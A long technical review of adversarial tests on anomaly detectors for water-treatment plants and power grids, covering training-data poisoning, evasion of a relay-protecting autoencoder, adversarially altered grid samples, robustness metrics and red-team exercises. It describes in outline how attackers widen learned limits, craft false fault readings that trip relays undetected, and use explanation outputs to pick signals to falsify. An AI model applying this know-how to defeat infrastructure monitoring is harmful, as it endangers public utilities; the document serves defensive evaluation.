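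| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Error after reducing the signals to their main combinations | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Histogram-based score (HBOS) | Rarity of each signal's value | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Cluster-based outlier factor (CBLOF) | Distance from large clusters of normal data | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate the sample from others | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
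| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from the centre of the data, ignoring outliers | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Detectors' performance after clean training did not predict their robustness. LOF, ABOD and KNN were among the five best detectors after clean training but became the three worst once the training data was corrupted. Random injection of 1% reduced LOF's score from 0.88 to 0.40, KNN's from 0.85 to 0.34 and ABOD's from 0.87 to 0.31. The LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.88 to 0.44, while the plain autoencoder declined gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%.

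These differences follow from how the detectors use their training data. KNN scores a sample by its closest neighbours in that data, so a few attack samples stored there as normal can make similar attacks look normal. PCA, HBOS and isolation forest summarise the training data as a whole, so 1% of it has little influence on the summary.

In at least one setting, LOF, ABOD and KNN missed more than about 70% of attack samples, compared with 14% to 23% after clean training. The false-negative rate can mislead by itself, because a detector that flagged every sample would miss no attacks, so Ozbek and colleagues advise reading it together with F1. Such a detector would have an F1 of 0.22 on these data, where 12% of the samples are attacks. The worst F1 scores of LOF, ABOD and KNN are at about this level, so these detectors had become practically worthless.

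Contaminated training data did not reduce isolation forest's performance, but that stability is not enough, because the detector missed 42% of attack samples even when trained on clean data. Ozbek and colleagues consider PCA and the SVM the best compromise on this benchmark. PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the LSTM autoencoder.

Similarity-targeted injection often did less damage than random injection in small amounts, but it caused severe failures in LOF, KNN and ABOD as the amount grew. A likely reason is that a 10% budget covers about 72% of the available attack samples, so both strategies inject mostly the same ones. Feature noise had little effect, though larger errors or a persistent bias could still cause damage.

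### Limits of the comparison

The researchers used clean data with correctly labelled attacks to set each detector's alarm threshold. An operator whose archive is contaminated may have no such data. Erba and colleagues set the threshold in their tests at the 99.5th percentile of the training errors. If an operator did the same, but 1% of the training data were attack samples that the network reproduced badly, the threshold would fall in the middle of those samples' errors, and the detector would miss about half of all similar samples.

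*Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection* (Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, 2025) studies the poisoning of training data from electricity meters. The detector computes a daily ratio from the consumption of 200 houses and learns upper and lower limits for the ratio's deviations. An attacker who falsifies readings from some of the meters during training widens these limits, so the detector misses later falsification.

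Their remedy is to learn the limits with loss functions that give extreme values less weight. The principle is the same as preferring a median to a mean. For the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and a poisoned 12, the mean is 4 but the median is still 2. They report that this reduces the impact of undetected attacks, with a trade-off in false alarms. The attacker in their tests doesn't know the detection model, so the results don't show how the remedy would perform against one who did.

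Ozbek and colleagues also note that none of their strategies is a worst-case attack. A detector that was stable in these tests could fail against poisoned data designed to defeat it, and PCA has a poor record against such attacks. Ozbek and colleagues cite 2009 work in which Rubinstein and colleagues distorted PCA-based detectors by shifting what the detectors learned as normal.

The way the researchers split the data probably affected the results in the opposite direction. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned individual samples at random to training, validation or testing. An attack sample injected into the training data could therefore come from one second before a sample in the test data. This makes the contamination unusually effective against detectors that rely on close neighbours. An attacker who contaminated the archive with one attack and later launched a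 different one might gain much less.

The LSTM autoencoder needs consecutive readings, so the researchers split its data chronologically and labelled whole windows. Its scores are therefore not strictly comparable with those of the other detectors. The samples used to contaminate its training data came from the random split, so some may belong to its test period.

The researchers also searched hundreds of configurations for the two neural networks, choosing the final ones partly by how they performed under contamination, but left most of the other detectors at or near their default settings. Despite the extra tuning, the neural networks were less stable than PCA and the SVM, though the ranking applies to these configurations on one testbed.

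The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, because only the attacker in Kravchik and colleagues' study had to get the data past a working detector. But the figures suggest that screening new data before training is worthwhile, even though screening alone didn't stop the poisoning.

### Checks on data, retraining and the retrained model

A tester should first find out who exported the training data, how they were labelled, and which incidents and maintenance periods they contain. This can be difficult even for a well-known benchmark such as SWaT. Ozbek and colleagues describe their main pool of 449,919 samples as a combination of SWaT's normal and attack recordings. MathWorks' *Water Treatment Anomaly Detection*, a software example, lists about that many samples for the attack recording alone and another 495,000 for the normal one. If the pool came only from the attack recording,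 its "normal" samples may include periods when the plant was still recovering from an attack.

Accidental contamination is common enough to check for even when no one suspects an intruder. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a comparison of countermeasures on four equipment-monitoring data sets, notes that supposedly normal training data often contain an unknown share of abnormal samples. Network detectors are also vulnerable to contaminated training data, and *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues, 2024) tested six deep-learning models for this weakness. A tester can measure a detector's sensitivity to contamination by adding known attack samples, preferably of attacks that don't appear in the test data, to a copy of the training data and retraining the detector on that copy.

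Removing samples with high anomaly scores catches only some poison. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes poison that makes a control system unstable without changing the score. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a sample lies from the average, allowing for how the signals vary together. The attack targeted the design of a controller, but the same score is widely used to find anomalies. Comparing the training data with an independent source, such as a second sensor on a separate connection, can reveal poison that the score misses. Kravchik and colleagues warn that the same attacker may be able to compromise redundant sensors of the same kind in the same place.

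The retraining rules need testing too. They determine whether new data must pass the old detector, how much old data remains in the mix, whether the threshold changes, and who approves the new model. In the 2022 study, mixing randomly chosen old and new data increased the number of poisoning samples needed but did not prevent the attack. Limiting how far the model can move in one update isn't enough either, because gradual poisoning moves it in small steps. In the tank example, the expected level moved by less than 0.10 in each update but by 0.17 in total. The tester should compare each new model with the original as well as with the one before it.

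That comparison requires a clean reference set that never enters the training data. The set has to include attacks, because Kravchik and colleagues designed their poison to leave the detector's behaviour on normal data unchanged. Running the detector on the set after every update would show whether it now misses an attack it used to detect. The set can only reveal changes in how the detector responds to the attacks it contains. Its normal samples also become outdated as the plant changes, so operators have to renew them from data they have verified separately.

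## Adversarial tests of detectors built for substations and power-system data

A detector in an electrical substation may receive only the current on a single line, whereas the detectors in the water studies usually compare dozens of readings from across a plant. An attacker on the substation therefore has fewer readings to keep consistent with one another. The substation detector also has to classify the current almost immediately, because the equipment it protects acts within a fraction of a second.

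### A detector that guards a protective relay

A protective relay measures current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the values indicate a fault. The simplest type, the instantaneous overcurrent relay, trips as soon as the current exceeds a set value, so anyone who can send it a falsely high reading can disconnect a healthy line. *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector designed to catch such readings.

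The detector is an autoencoder that receives the relay's measurements of electrical current in windows of 240 samples. It must flag only fabricated measurements and accept those from a real short circuit, because the relay exists to respond to short circuits.

The researchers simulated a benchmark grid in which three substations and four transmission lines connect a power plant to the rest of the network. They first tried two simple attacks, changing the settings of the equipment that measures the current and injecting high current readings through the substation's local network. Without a detector, both attacks tripped the line. The autoencoder detected both of these attacks, which are the kind used in ordinary tests, with 100% precision and 100% recall.

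### A false short circuit that trips the relay

The attacker in the main experiment can falsify the current readings and has white-box knowledge of the detector, as a disgruntled employee or a contractor who helped install it might. The attacker knows nothing about the grid except that the target substation serves a generator, and has no information about the generator's parameters, the substation's layout or the surrounding network.

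A falsified window of readings has to meet two conditions:

reconstruction error < the detector's threshold

highest current ≥ the relay's trip setting

In the water studies, the disturbance continued whatever the sensors reported, so the attacker only had to evade the detector. Here the false reading itself causes the harm, so it must also trip the relay. Suppose the relay trips at 5 times the normal peak current and the detector raises an alarm when the error exceeds 0.020. A falsified window with a peak of 6 times normal and an error of 0.050 would trip the relay but raise the alarm. A window with a peak of 4 and an error of 0.010 would evade the detector but leave the line in service. A window with a peak of 6 and an error of 0.010 would trip the relay without raising the alarm.

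The researchers started the search for such a window with a short circuit from a small simulated distribution system whose generator, voltage and layout all differed from the target's. This fault could not get past the detector in its original form, but after the search had adjusted it, the falsified readings evaded the detector in 100% of cases. The relay receives a continuous stream, and a jump between neighbouring windows could have revealed the attack, so the researchers also had to make the windows fit together.

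The search failed when it started from normal current readings scaled up to fault level. It reduced the reconstruction error, but not enough. These readings presumably lack the shape of a real fault, and gradual adjustment did not produce it. A tester who tried only this starting point would have wrongly concluded that the detector was robust.

Khaw and colleagues don't state how many falsified sequences the 100% figure is based on. They tested one detector on one simulated grid. Their data are confidential, so other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly. They also report no run in which the simulated relay received the final falsified readings. Those readings exceed the relay's setting, so under its rule the relay would trip wrongly. In practice, the attacker's messages would also have to reach the relay and get past any network monitoring, and the experiment tested neither step.

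### The advice before field use

The researchers advise operators to adequately assess the robustness of learned detectors before deploying them at full scale in the field. Their results support this advice well, because the same detector caught every simple attack but none of the attacks that the search built from the borrowed fault.

They also recommend keeping the detector's parameters and information about the substation confidential. The evidence for this is weaker, because the attacker succeeded with almost no knowledge of the substation, and the study did not test an attacker who lacked the detector's parameters. In the water studies, black-box attackers often did nearly as well as white-box ones. Secrecy would also do little against the insiders and contractors in the threat model.

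Other defences are limited too. According to Khaw and colleagues, devices at this level cannot encrypt their messages because protection has to act so quickly. Like Erba and colleagues, they doubt that adversarial training would work for an autoencoder.

In the WADI water-system tests, falsifying two well-chosen sensors cut the detector's recall by more than half. This contradicts one reason given for considering water systems harder to attack than substations, which is that an attacker would have to falsify most of a plant's sensors. But a substation detector that relies on a few local measurements is still vulnerable, because an intruder who controls them leaves it no independent data to compare them with.

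### Classifiers trained on labelled grid events

Other tests on power-system data use classifiers that learn from labelled attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Anthi, Williams and colleagues tested a random forest and J48, a program that builds a single decision tree. They published a journal version under the same title in 2021.

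The papers use data from a scaled-down power system with two generators, four relays and four circuit breakers, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Of the 128 values in each sample, 116 come from four phasor measurement units, which record the size and phase angle of voltages and currents against a common clock. The other 12 come from control-room, relay and security logs. The data set records a laboratory system, not an operating grid, although the papers call it "authentic" and "representative".

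The data set contains 55,663 attack samples and 22,714 benign ones. The attacks include commands that open a breaker, changes that stop a relay from responding to a fault, and false data that imitate a fault. The papers also list short circuits and line maintenance among the attack scenarios, although both occur on grids that are not under attack.

The attacker is an insider, such as the chief network engineer, who has the full data set and knows which signals the detector uses but not which algorithm. The insider trains a neural network as a substitute, finds changes to the attack samples that mislead it, and uses the same changes against the real classifier. Erba, Murillo and colleagues object that labelled attacks are hard to obtain. This objection applies to an outsider, but perhaps not to an insider with access to the defender's archive.

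The altered attacks lowered the random forest's score by 16 percentage points and J48's by 20 in the preprint, but by 6 and 11 points in the journal version.

### Why the same experiment produced two sets of figures

The main reason is probably the mix of samples in the test set. Both versions tested the classifiers on 8,989 benign samples. The preprint also used 22,362 attack samples, so attacks made up 71% of the test set. For the journal version, the researchers wanted benign samples to outnumber attacks, as in comparable work, and according to the published counts they kept only 3,596 attack samples, or 29% of the test set.

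The mix matters because both versions report a weighted F1 score. This calculates F1 separately for attacks and for benign samples, then averages the two in proportion to the number of samples in each class. The researchers altered only the attack samples. In the journal version, the random forest's F1 on attacks fell from 0.43 to 0.29, while its F1 on benign samples slipped from 0.69 to 0.66. The weighted scores are

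before: 0.29 × 0.43 + 0.71 × 0.69 = 0.61

after: 0.29 × 0.29 + 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.55

The large drop on attacks therefore counts for less than a third of the result. Applying the journal version's detection rates to the preprint's mix of samples brings the drops close to those in the preprint:

| | Attacks in the test set | Drop, random forest | Drop, J48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, as reported | 71% | 16 points | 20 points |
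| Journal version, as reported | 29% | 6 points | 11 points |
| Journal version's detection rates, preprint's mix | 71% | 15 points | 22 points |

Neither version gives this explanation. For the journal version, the researchers changed the mix and also trained the classifiers on equal numbers of attack and benign samples.

The published figures are also inconsistent in places. The preprint gives the random forest's lowest score as 0.57, but the score calculated from its counts is 0.51, which fits the reported drop of 16 points. In the journal version, the counts for J48 give a drop of about 8 points instead of 11. Its tables for altered samples also appear to swap the two classifiers' benign results. The figures of 0.43, 0.29, 0.69 and 0.66 above correct for this.

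The share of samples that each classifier flagged is easier to interpret than a weighted score. These rates come from the journal version's counts, using the altered samples that the researchers later chose for retraining because they had lowered the scores significantly:

| Classifier | Original attacks flagged | Altered attacks flagged | Benign samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 54% | 34% | 38% |
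| J48 | 56% | 27% | 42% |

After the alteration, both classifiers flagged attacks less often than benign samples. But they were poor detectors even before the alteration. A detector that misses almost half of all attacks and raises false alarms on more than a third of benign samples would be of little use in a control room.

The random forest's starting score of 0.61 on the test set is unexpectedly low, because it had scored 0.94 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. The researchers split the data into training and test sets at random, so the two scores should have been similar. A difference in how they prepared the two sets could explain the gap. The measured drops may therefore be a poor guide to how a well-functioning classifier would respond.

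Some alterations also made attacks easier to detect. One setting raised the share of attacks that J48 flagged from 56% to 68%. An attacker who could not test the settings on the real detector would not know which one to choose.

### Retraining on the altered attacks

Anthi and colleagues then added 10% of the altered attack samples to the training data and tested the classifiers on samples altered with other settings. The random forest improved at every setting and scored 0.76 at one. J48 scored 0.80 at one setting but improved significantly at only about 30% of them.

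The test favours the defence in two ways. The researchers made the samples for every setting from the same original attacks, so some test samples were variants of attacks that the retrained classifier had been trained on. The attacker also did not adapt to the retrained classifiers. The researchers note that adversarial training may not be enough, because it is hard to anticipate every kind of attack.

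### An attacker who trains on separate data

*Penetrating the Power Grid*, by Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek of Brno University of Technology and Linköping University, uses the same data set to study what they consider a more realistic attacker. They criticise earlier work for assuming that attackers know everything about a detector or can query it without limit. They describe attackers by their access to the training data, the signals used, the model, feedback from the detector, and the traffic or data to be altered.

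Their attacker is again an insider who knows the signals but not the model. They split the data into two similar parts and trained the defender's classifiers on one and the attacker's substitutes on the other, so the attacker did not have the defender's training samples. Half the samples in each part were attacks.

They tested a random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the previous ones) and naive Bayes (which treats the signals as independent). One attack shifted every signal by a small step. The other changed selected signals, using the same method as Anthi and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

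| Classifier | Unaltered | All signals, step 0.001 | All signals, step 0.05 | All signals, step 0.45 | Selected signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6 | 92.4 | 88.0 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Random forest | 84.7 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 68.0 | 64.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |

The random forest was 85% accurate before the attack, while Anthi and colleagues' random forest classified only about 60% of the journal version's test samples correctly. This difference strengthens the suspicion that something other than the difficulty of the data limited the accuracy of Anthi and colleagues' model. The XGBoost results are the most informative because XGBoost was a good detector before the attack, whereas naive Bayes was not much better than chance on these balanced data.

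The drop in accuracy understates the effect on attack detection because the test set, as the researchers describe it, also included unaltered benign samples. If attacks made up half of the test set and the benign results did not change, XGBoost's 24-point drop in accuracy means that the share of attacks it detected fell by about 47 points.

The claim to realism is only partly justified. Separating the attacker's data from the defender's makes the test fairer, but the detector in the threat model analyses network traffic records, while most of the data are electrical measurements. The largest step, 0.45, would be nearly half the range of a signal scaled from 0 to 1, and Mutua and colleagues acknowledge that large changes are easier to notice.

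The measurements also depend on one another. The data set includes the voltages of the three phases and three sequence components, which are voltages calculated from them. Shifting each value separately would break this relationship, so a simple arithmetic check could expose the falsification. The study claims that its altered samples respect the constraints of the domain and preserve the logic of the attack, but it reports no test of either.

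Some kinds of attack may degrade detectors more than others. Mutua and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Asimopoulos and colleagues that tested four detection models for IEC 60870-5-104, a power-grid control protocol. All four performed worse on samples from a generative neural network than on samples altered in small steps. More recently, Ghosh and colleagues found in tests on water-system data that their query-based attack was more effective than attacks that relied on a substitute model. Tests with substitute models may therefore underestimate how well an attacker could evade a detector by querying it.

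### When an alteration makes the attack harmless

An altered attack sample can pass as normal either because the detector is wrong or because the sample no longer represents an attack. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a water supply. An attacker cuts off a district by closing a valve, whose position ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). If a tester changes the valve's value to 1 to deceive the detector, the detector correctly classifies the sample as normal, because water is flowing again. A test that counts this as a successful evasion makes the detector look less robust than it is.

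A tester has to specify whether a falsified value reaches only the detector or also the controller, because a value that reaches the controller can change what the equipment does. If an attacker changes only the reports sent to the control room, a valve can stay closed while it is reported as open.

The relay study avoided the problem by making the trip setting a condition of the search, but the tests on the Mississippi and Oak Ridge data did not. Suppose an attack imitates a short circuit with a false current above a relay's setting, and the alteration lowers the current below that setting. The classifier might classify the sample as benign, but the relay would no longer trip.

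In *VAASI*, Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023) criticize Anthi and colleagues' study for not ensuring that altered samples remained abnormal or that discrete values remained valid. A relay's status flag, for example, can take only certain values, and a rule checker could reject anything in between. Some of the evasions behind the reported drops may therefore be attacks that would have done no harm or that a simpler check would have stopped.

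### A robustness measure that discards harmless samples

The 2022 method, developed mainly at the University of Murcia, tries to filter out the harmless samples. The researchers train "support models" on the same data as the detector under test, but use different types of model. If most of these models also classify an altered attack as normal, the method treats it as truly normal and discards it. It counts the remaining samples as real evasions.

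The robustness of the detector is the average relative size of the change in those samples:

ER = the mean of ‖original − altered‖ / ‖original‖

ER stands for empirical robustness, and the double bars denote the length of a vector. A higher ER means an attacker had to change the data more.

Consider an attack sample with two signals, valve position and water flow, scaled so that zero is the average. The attack has closed the valve and almost stopped the flow, giving (−3, −4), a vector of length 5. A tester produces three altered versions that all pass the detector, and two support models then judge them:

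| Altered sample | Length of the change | Relative change | Support models | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −2) | 2 | 0.4 | Both say abnormal | Yes |
| (0, −4) | 3 | 0.6 | One says abnormal | Yes |
| (0, 0) | 5 | 1.0 | Both say normal | No |

In the third sample, the valve and the flow are back at their average values, so the attack has disappeared. Without that sample, the robustness is the mean of 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.5. Including it would raise the robustness to 0.67 and make the detector seem harder to evade than it is. Counting harmless samples therefore increases the number of apparent evasions, but it can also inflate the measured robustness, because producing a harmless sample usually takes a large change.

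The researchers tried the method on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Kravchik and colleagues also used. They compared two neural networks, an LSTM and a convolutional network, with a random forest and XGBoost as support models. The attacker had white-box access.

| | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on unaltered data | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| Altered samples that passed the detector | 3,007,479 | 2,652,192 |
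| Discarded as harmless | 15% | 10% |
| Counted as real evasions | 2,545,456 | 2,382,082 |
| Median relative change | 1.110 | 0.601 |

By this measure, the convolutional network was almost twice as robust as the LSTM. It also scored higher on an established measure that estimates the smallest change needed to alter a verdict. Without the filter, both networks would have appeared about twice as robust. Perales Gómez and colleagues recommend choosing the more robust model unless its detection performance is significantly worse than that of the alternatives. Here the convolutional network was both more robust and better at detection.

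But attacks succeeded more often against the convolutional network. The researchers started with 4 million attack samples for each network, and about 64% became real evasions against the convolutional network, compared with 60% against the LSTM. The robustness measure averages only over successful attacks, so it doesn't show how many failed. An operator comparing detectors would need both the robustness measure and the success rate.

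The relative change is also hard to interpret physically. The attack's settings limited the change in each signal to half a standard deviation, so a value of 1.110 does not mean that the data were completely rewritten. The ratio can be large because the researchers scaled the data around their average, which makes the denominator small when an attack departs only slightly from that average. The same change therefore produces a larger ratio in a mild attack than in a severe one.

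### How well support models recognise harm

The support models were less accurate than the detectors they helped evaluate, with F1 scores of 0.844 for the random forest and 0.781 for XGBoost. Perales Gómez and colleagues call the choice of support models the method's most critical limitation, because different choices can change the robustness figures. They recommend models that give stable results when retrained.

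An alteration that deceives the detector may also deceive the support models, in which case the method discards a dangerous evasion as harmless. The researchers try to reduce this risk by using support models of a different type, but attacks often transfer between types, as the tests on power-system data suggest. The support models can also make the opposite error and keep a sample that looks abnormal but would do no damage, such as an impossible combination of readings.

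In 2022, the Murcia researchers counted samples that resembled neither normal operation nor a known attack as real evasions. In 2023, they wrote that such samples had lost their abnormal behaviour and would not affect the physical process. In practice, however, they still checked samples with a classifier, which cannot show what the equipment would do.

If the tester knows the rule that determines when data causes harm, it is safer to check the altered data against that rule directly. This is easy for an overcurrent relay because its setting is a number. For a more complicated attack, the tester could feed the altered data into a simulation of the relays and the grid and count only the samples that still cause a wrongful trip, prevent a necessary one or lead to other specified damage. Support models are more useful when no such simulation exists.

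### Explanations that show an attacker what to change

Explanation tools can help operators understand why a detector raised an alarm by estimating how much each signal contributed to the decision. An attacker can use the same estimates to choose which signals to falsify. Perales Gómez and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with SHAP, a widely used explanation method, on a supervised detector trained on WADI data.

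The attack used the explanations to select the most influential signals for each sample and changed only those. It also kept discrete values valid and tried to restore samples that had become harmless. It balanced the number of evasions against the size of the changes better than two established attacks did. Smaller changes to fewer signals are harder for a human expert to spot.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the attack also included the other two improvements. The attacker had access to the model and could have estimated each signal's influence without SHAP. The experiment therefore does not show how much an intruder would gain from seeing only the explanations on an operator's screen. A tester can measure this by running the same attack with and without the explanations, and should list any explanations that the system displays or stores among the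 things the attacker can read.

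## Red-team exercises on running industrial equipment

An attack algorithm run on a data set searches only among the changes its designer allowed, while the people on a red team also choose how to get in, which equipment to attack and when. If the equipment is running, the plant responds to their actions, and defenders may respond too. The rules must prevent damage and injury, which limits what both sides can try.

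*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest on Industrial Control* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) gives an example of how the plant's state affects an attack on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. An attacker holds a tank's reported level at 790 millimetres while the real level is much lower. This might do no harm while another tank further along stays full. When that tank needs water, the controller starts the pump between them, and the pump runs dry.

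### From the rules of engagement to the retest

A red-team evaluation starts by setting its scope and rules of engagement, which cover the systems the team may attack and who can stop the test. iTrust, the research centre in Singapore that runs SWaT, regularly holds an exercise called the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS). According to iTrust's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025), teams could explore the network freely, but before each attack they had to tell a judge their goal and method and wait for approval. This procedure also gives the evaluators a start time for every attack.

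The access given to the team determines which threat model the results apply to. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (Antonioli, Ghaeini et al., 2017) describes three attacker profiles from the first SWaT exercise, held in 2016. The "cybercriminal" controlled a computer on the plant's network but had no administrator account or engineering software. The "insider" had an administrator account, engineering software and physical access, but no hacking tools. The "strong attacker" had the capabilities of both. All teams received technical details of the plant a month in advance, along with published papers on the detectors.

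Physical safety limits protect the plant but reduce what the test can show. In 2016, teams earned points only for attacks whose effects they could undo. The judges stopped one attack on the chemical dosing before the water quality suffered, and another on the network before it affected the process. Stopping an attack early leaves it unclear how much harm it would have done and whether a detector would have noticed it later. After each team's turn, an operator had to restore the network, the process, the devices and the stored data so one team's attacks did not affect the next team's results.

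The attack objectives and the scoring determine what the attackers try hardest to do. The 2016 score for an attack was

score = goal × control × detection × profile

The goal was worth 100 to 200 points. The control factor ranged from 0.2, for a random influence on the process, to 1.0, for setting a value that the judges chose. The detection factor was 2 − x/6, where x is how many of the six detectors the attack set off. The profile factor was 2 for the cybercriminal, 1.5 for the insider and 1 for the strong attacker.

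Suppose a cybercriminal brings a tank to exactly the level the judges asked for, a goal worth 160 points, and sets off three of the six detectors. The score is 160 × 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 480. It would have been 640 with no alarms and 320 with all six. Evading every detector therefore doubled the score compared with triggering them all, and so did choosing the cybercriminal profile, which had less access, over the strong attacker.

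Evaluators also need an independent record of when each attack began, what it changed and when each alarm came. The plant's historian is not enough, because attackers may alter it, as some did at SWaT in 2017. At the 2025 finals, iTrust recorded the screens of all team members, although it expected teams to verify their own attacks.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm. How much it matters depends on how quickly the plant becomes dangerous. If a tank would overflow after 20 minutes, an alarm after two minutes leaves time to act, while an alarm after 19 is almost useless, yet both add one to a simple count of detections. People also have to act on the alarm. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government agency CISA simulated intrusions at two US organisations. One security team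 stopped the intrusion within minutes, while the other received alerts but largely let it continue.

After the defenders fix the weaknesses, a retest should repeat the old attacks to check the fixes. It should also include new attacks, because a detector tuned to the first set may still miss others.

### The SWaT Security Showdown

In 2016, six attack teams, three from industry and three from universities, each had three hours to attack the plant. Six detection systems ran at the same time, and the teams running them could raise alarms but not intervene. The second exercise took place on 8 and 9 June 2017, according to the event report by Furtado, Goh and colleagues (2017), *S3-17*. It had five attack teams and four defence teams. The attackers prepared and tested their attacks in two four-hour sessions and then had two hours to demonstrate them.

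The most detailed results are for Water Defense, a detector that Adepu and Mathur developed. It uses hand-written rules, not a learned model. One rule is that water must flow into a tank when its inlet valve is open, and another is that the tank's level must change in line with inflow and outflow. The rules run inside the PLCs. For 2017, the researchers added a second version that applies the same rules to data from the historian.

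| Test | Attacks | Detected by the PLC version | Detected by the historian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own tests | 37 | 33 (89%) | – |
| 2016 exercise | 18 | 10 (56%) | – |
| 2017 exercise | 31 | 21 (68%) | 24 (77%) |

The PLC version detected 63% of the attacks in the two exercises combined, compared with 89% in its developers' own tests. Adepu and Mathur attribute the difference to the kinds of attack the teams chose. In 2016, six of the eight missed attacks, including one that blanked the operators' screen, did not disturb the process while the researchers were observing it. Without those six, the detector caught 10 of the remaining 12 attacks, or 83%, which is close to the developers' result.

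The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the teams evaded the rules. It shows that outsiders attacked things the rules did not cover, and an operator who cannot see the plant is still in danger. The other two misses revealed gaps in the rules themselves, which did not cover filter cleaning or water chemistry.

The researchers added rules after the 2016 exercise, and the PLC version's detection rate then rose from 56% to 68%. But the attacks had also changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the new rules.

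The 2017 results depend strongly on the target:

| Target | Attacks | PLC version | Historian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, pumps, pressure, tank levels and chemical dosing | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Communication with PLCs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Values on the operators' screens | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Data in the historian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Connections between PLCs and field equipment | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only the historian version detected attacks on the historian, because the altered data never reached the PLCs. Neither version detected any of the four attacks that interfered with the connections to field equipment. These attacks lasted only a few seconds, during which the PLCs kept using the last values they had received, and those values broke no rule. Adepu and Mathur think their detector would probably have detected a longer interruption. Frozen readings also defeated five of six detectors in Erba's tests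 on recorded data.

Antonioli and colleagues compared two detectors on four of the 2016 attacks. One, ARGUS, appears to be Water Defense under another name. The other, HAMIDS, monitors network traffic. HAMIDS detected two attacks that disrupted communications without affecting the process, and ARGUS missed both. ARGUS detected a change to the chemical dosing made from an operator panel, which HAMIDS missed because the traffic looked ordinary. Both detected a falsified tank level. The comparison supports using process and network monitoring together, but four attacks are too few to estimate how much this would improve detection.

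The exercises do not provide a false-positive rate. The judges recorded only attacks that achieved their objective, so nobody counted the alarms during failed attempts. Adepu and Mathur report no false alarms in normal operation after the 2017 exercise. However, they don't count an alarm caused by a valve that opens too slowly as false, because the valve is behaving abnormally. An operator who has to investigate every such alarm might count it as false.

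### Whether the teams tried to deceive the detectors

The 2016 scoring gave teams a reason to evade the detectors, and the papers they received described how some of the detectors worked. The stated aim of one 2017 attack was to lower a tank's level without raising any alarm, but both versions of Water Defense detected it. Other teams falsified readings that the detectors also used, but mostly to mislead a controller or an operator, or to corrupt the stored data, rather than to hide a physical disturbance from a particular detector.

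Adepu and Mathur discuss full concealment only as a possibility. To hide that a pump is running, an attacker would have to report it as off and falsify the levels of two tanks and the flow between them. The false readings would also have to agree with those from later stages of the plant. Adepu and Mathur consider this a significant challenge, but they acknowledge that Water Defense fails against replayed data.

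The lack of successful concealment is weak evidence that concealment is hard. In a survey after the 2016 exercise, the attackers estimated that they would need nearly nine hours on average to prepare their attacks on the testbed, but their live sessions lasted only three hours. Researchers who designed concealment attacks for the same plant had far more time and could retry failed attacks on recordings. HAMIDS also ran on a separate network that the teams could not reach, so they could not attack the detector's software.

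At the 2022 exercise, a red team tested a detector that combined hand-written rules with models trained on normal operation. The detector caught 19 of 22 attacks and raised three false alarms. Its developers argue that the three missed attacks did not make the process depart from its design. Both the detector and the red team came from iTrust, so the test was less independent than those of 2016 and 2017. The attackers had objectives such as draining a tank or repeatedly opening and closing a valve, so the exercise tested how well the detector recognised physical attacks. It did not test the detector against readings computed to deceive its models.

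The exercise has since grown. iTrust's *CISS 2025* (2025) lists 61 registered teams, ten of which reached the finals. Each finalist had four hours on connected water-treatment, water-distribution and power testbeds. The organisers offered extra points for stealth, which they judged by how many packets a team sent and by the alarms it set off in a signature-based detector, which looks for known attack patterns in network traffic. A team could therefore score well on stealth while causing an obvious physical anomaly, and had no particular reason to study a machine-learning detector that monitors process values. iTrust's *CISS 2026* (2026) reports that 70 teams signed up for the tenth edition, whose finals took place in September. Neither event page gives results for detectors.

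### Restarting an isolated grid on Plum Island

Unlike the defenders at SWaT, who only watched, defenders in exercises run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had to restore power during a cyberattack. DARPA started its Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS) programme in 2016 to prepare for a black start under attack (DARPA, 2021). A black start restores power to a substation or part of a grid without drawing on an outside transmission network. The aim was to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*.

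DARPA gradually made its exercises more realistic. Defense One (2018) reports that the first two took place in laboratories and the third, a small one, on Plum Island, off Long Island. The fourth and largest began there in November 2018. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes an isolated grid that the planners built using equipment from the Long Island Power Authority. Its lines carried 13,200 volts, according to E&E News. Isolating the grid was the main safeguard for the public, because the attackers could cut the power without affecting any customers, but the people working on the live equipment still needed protection.

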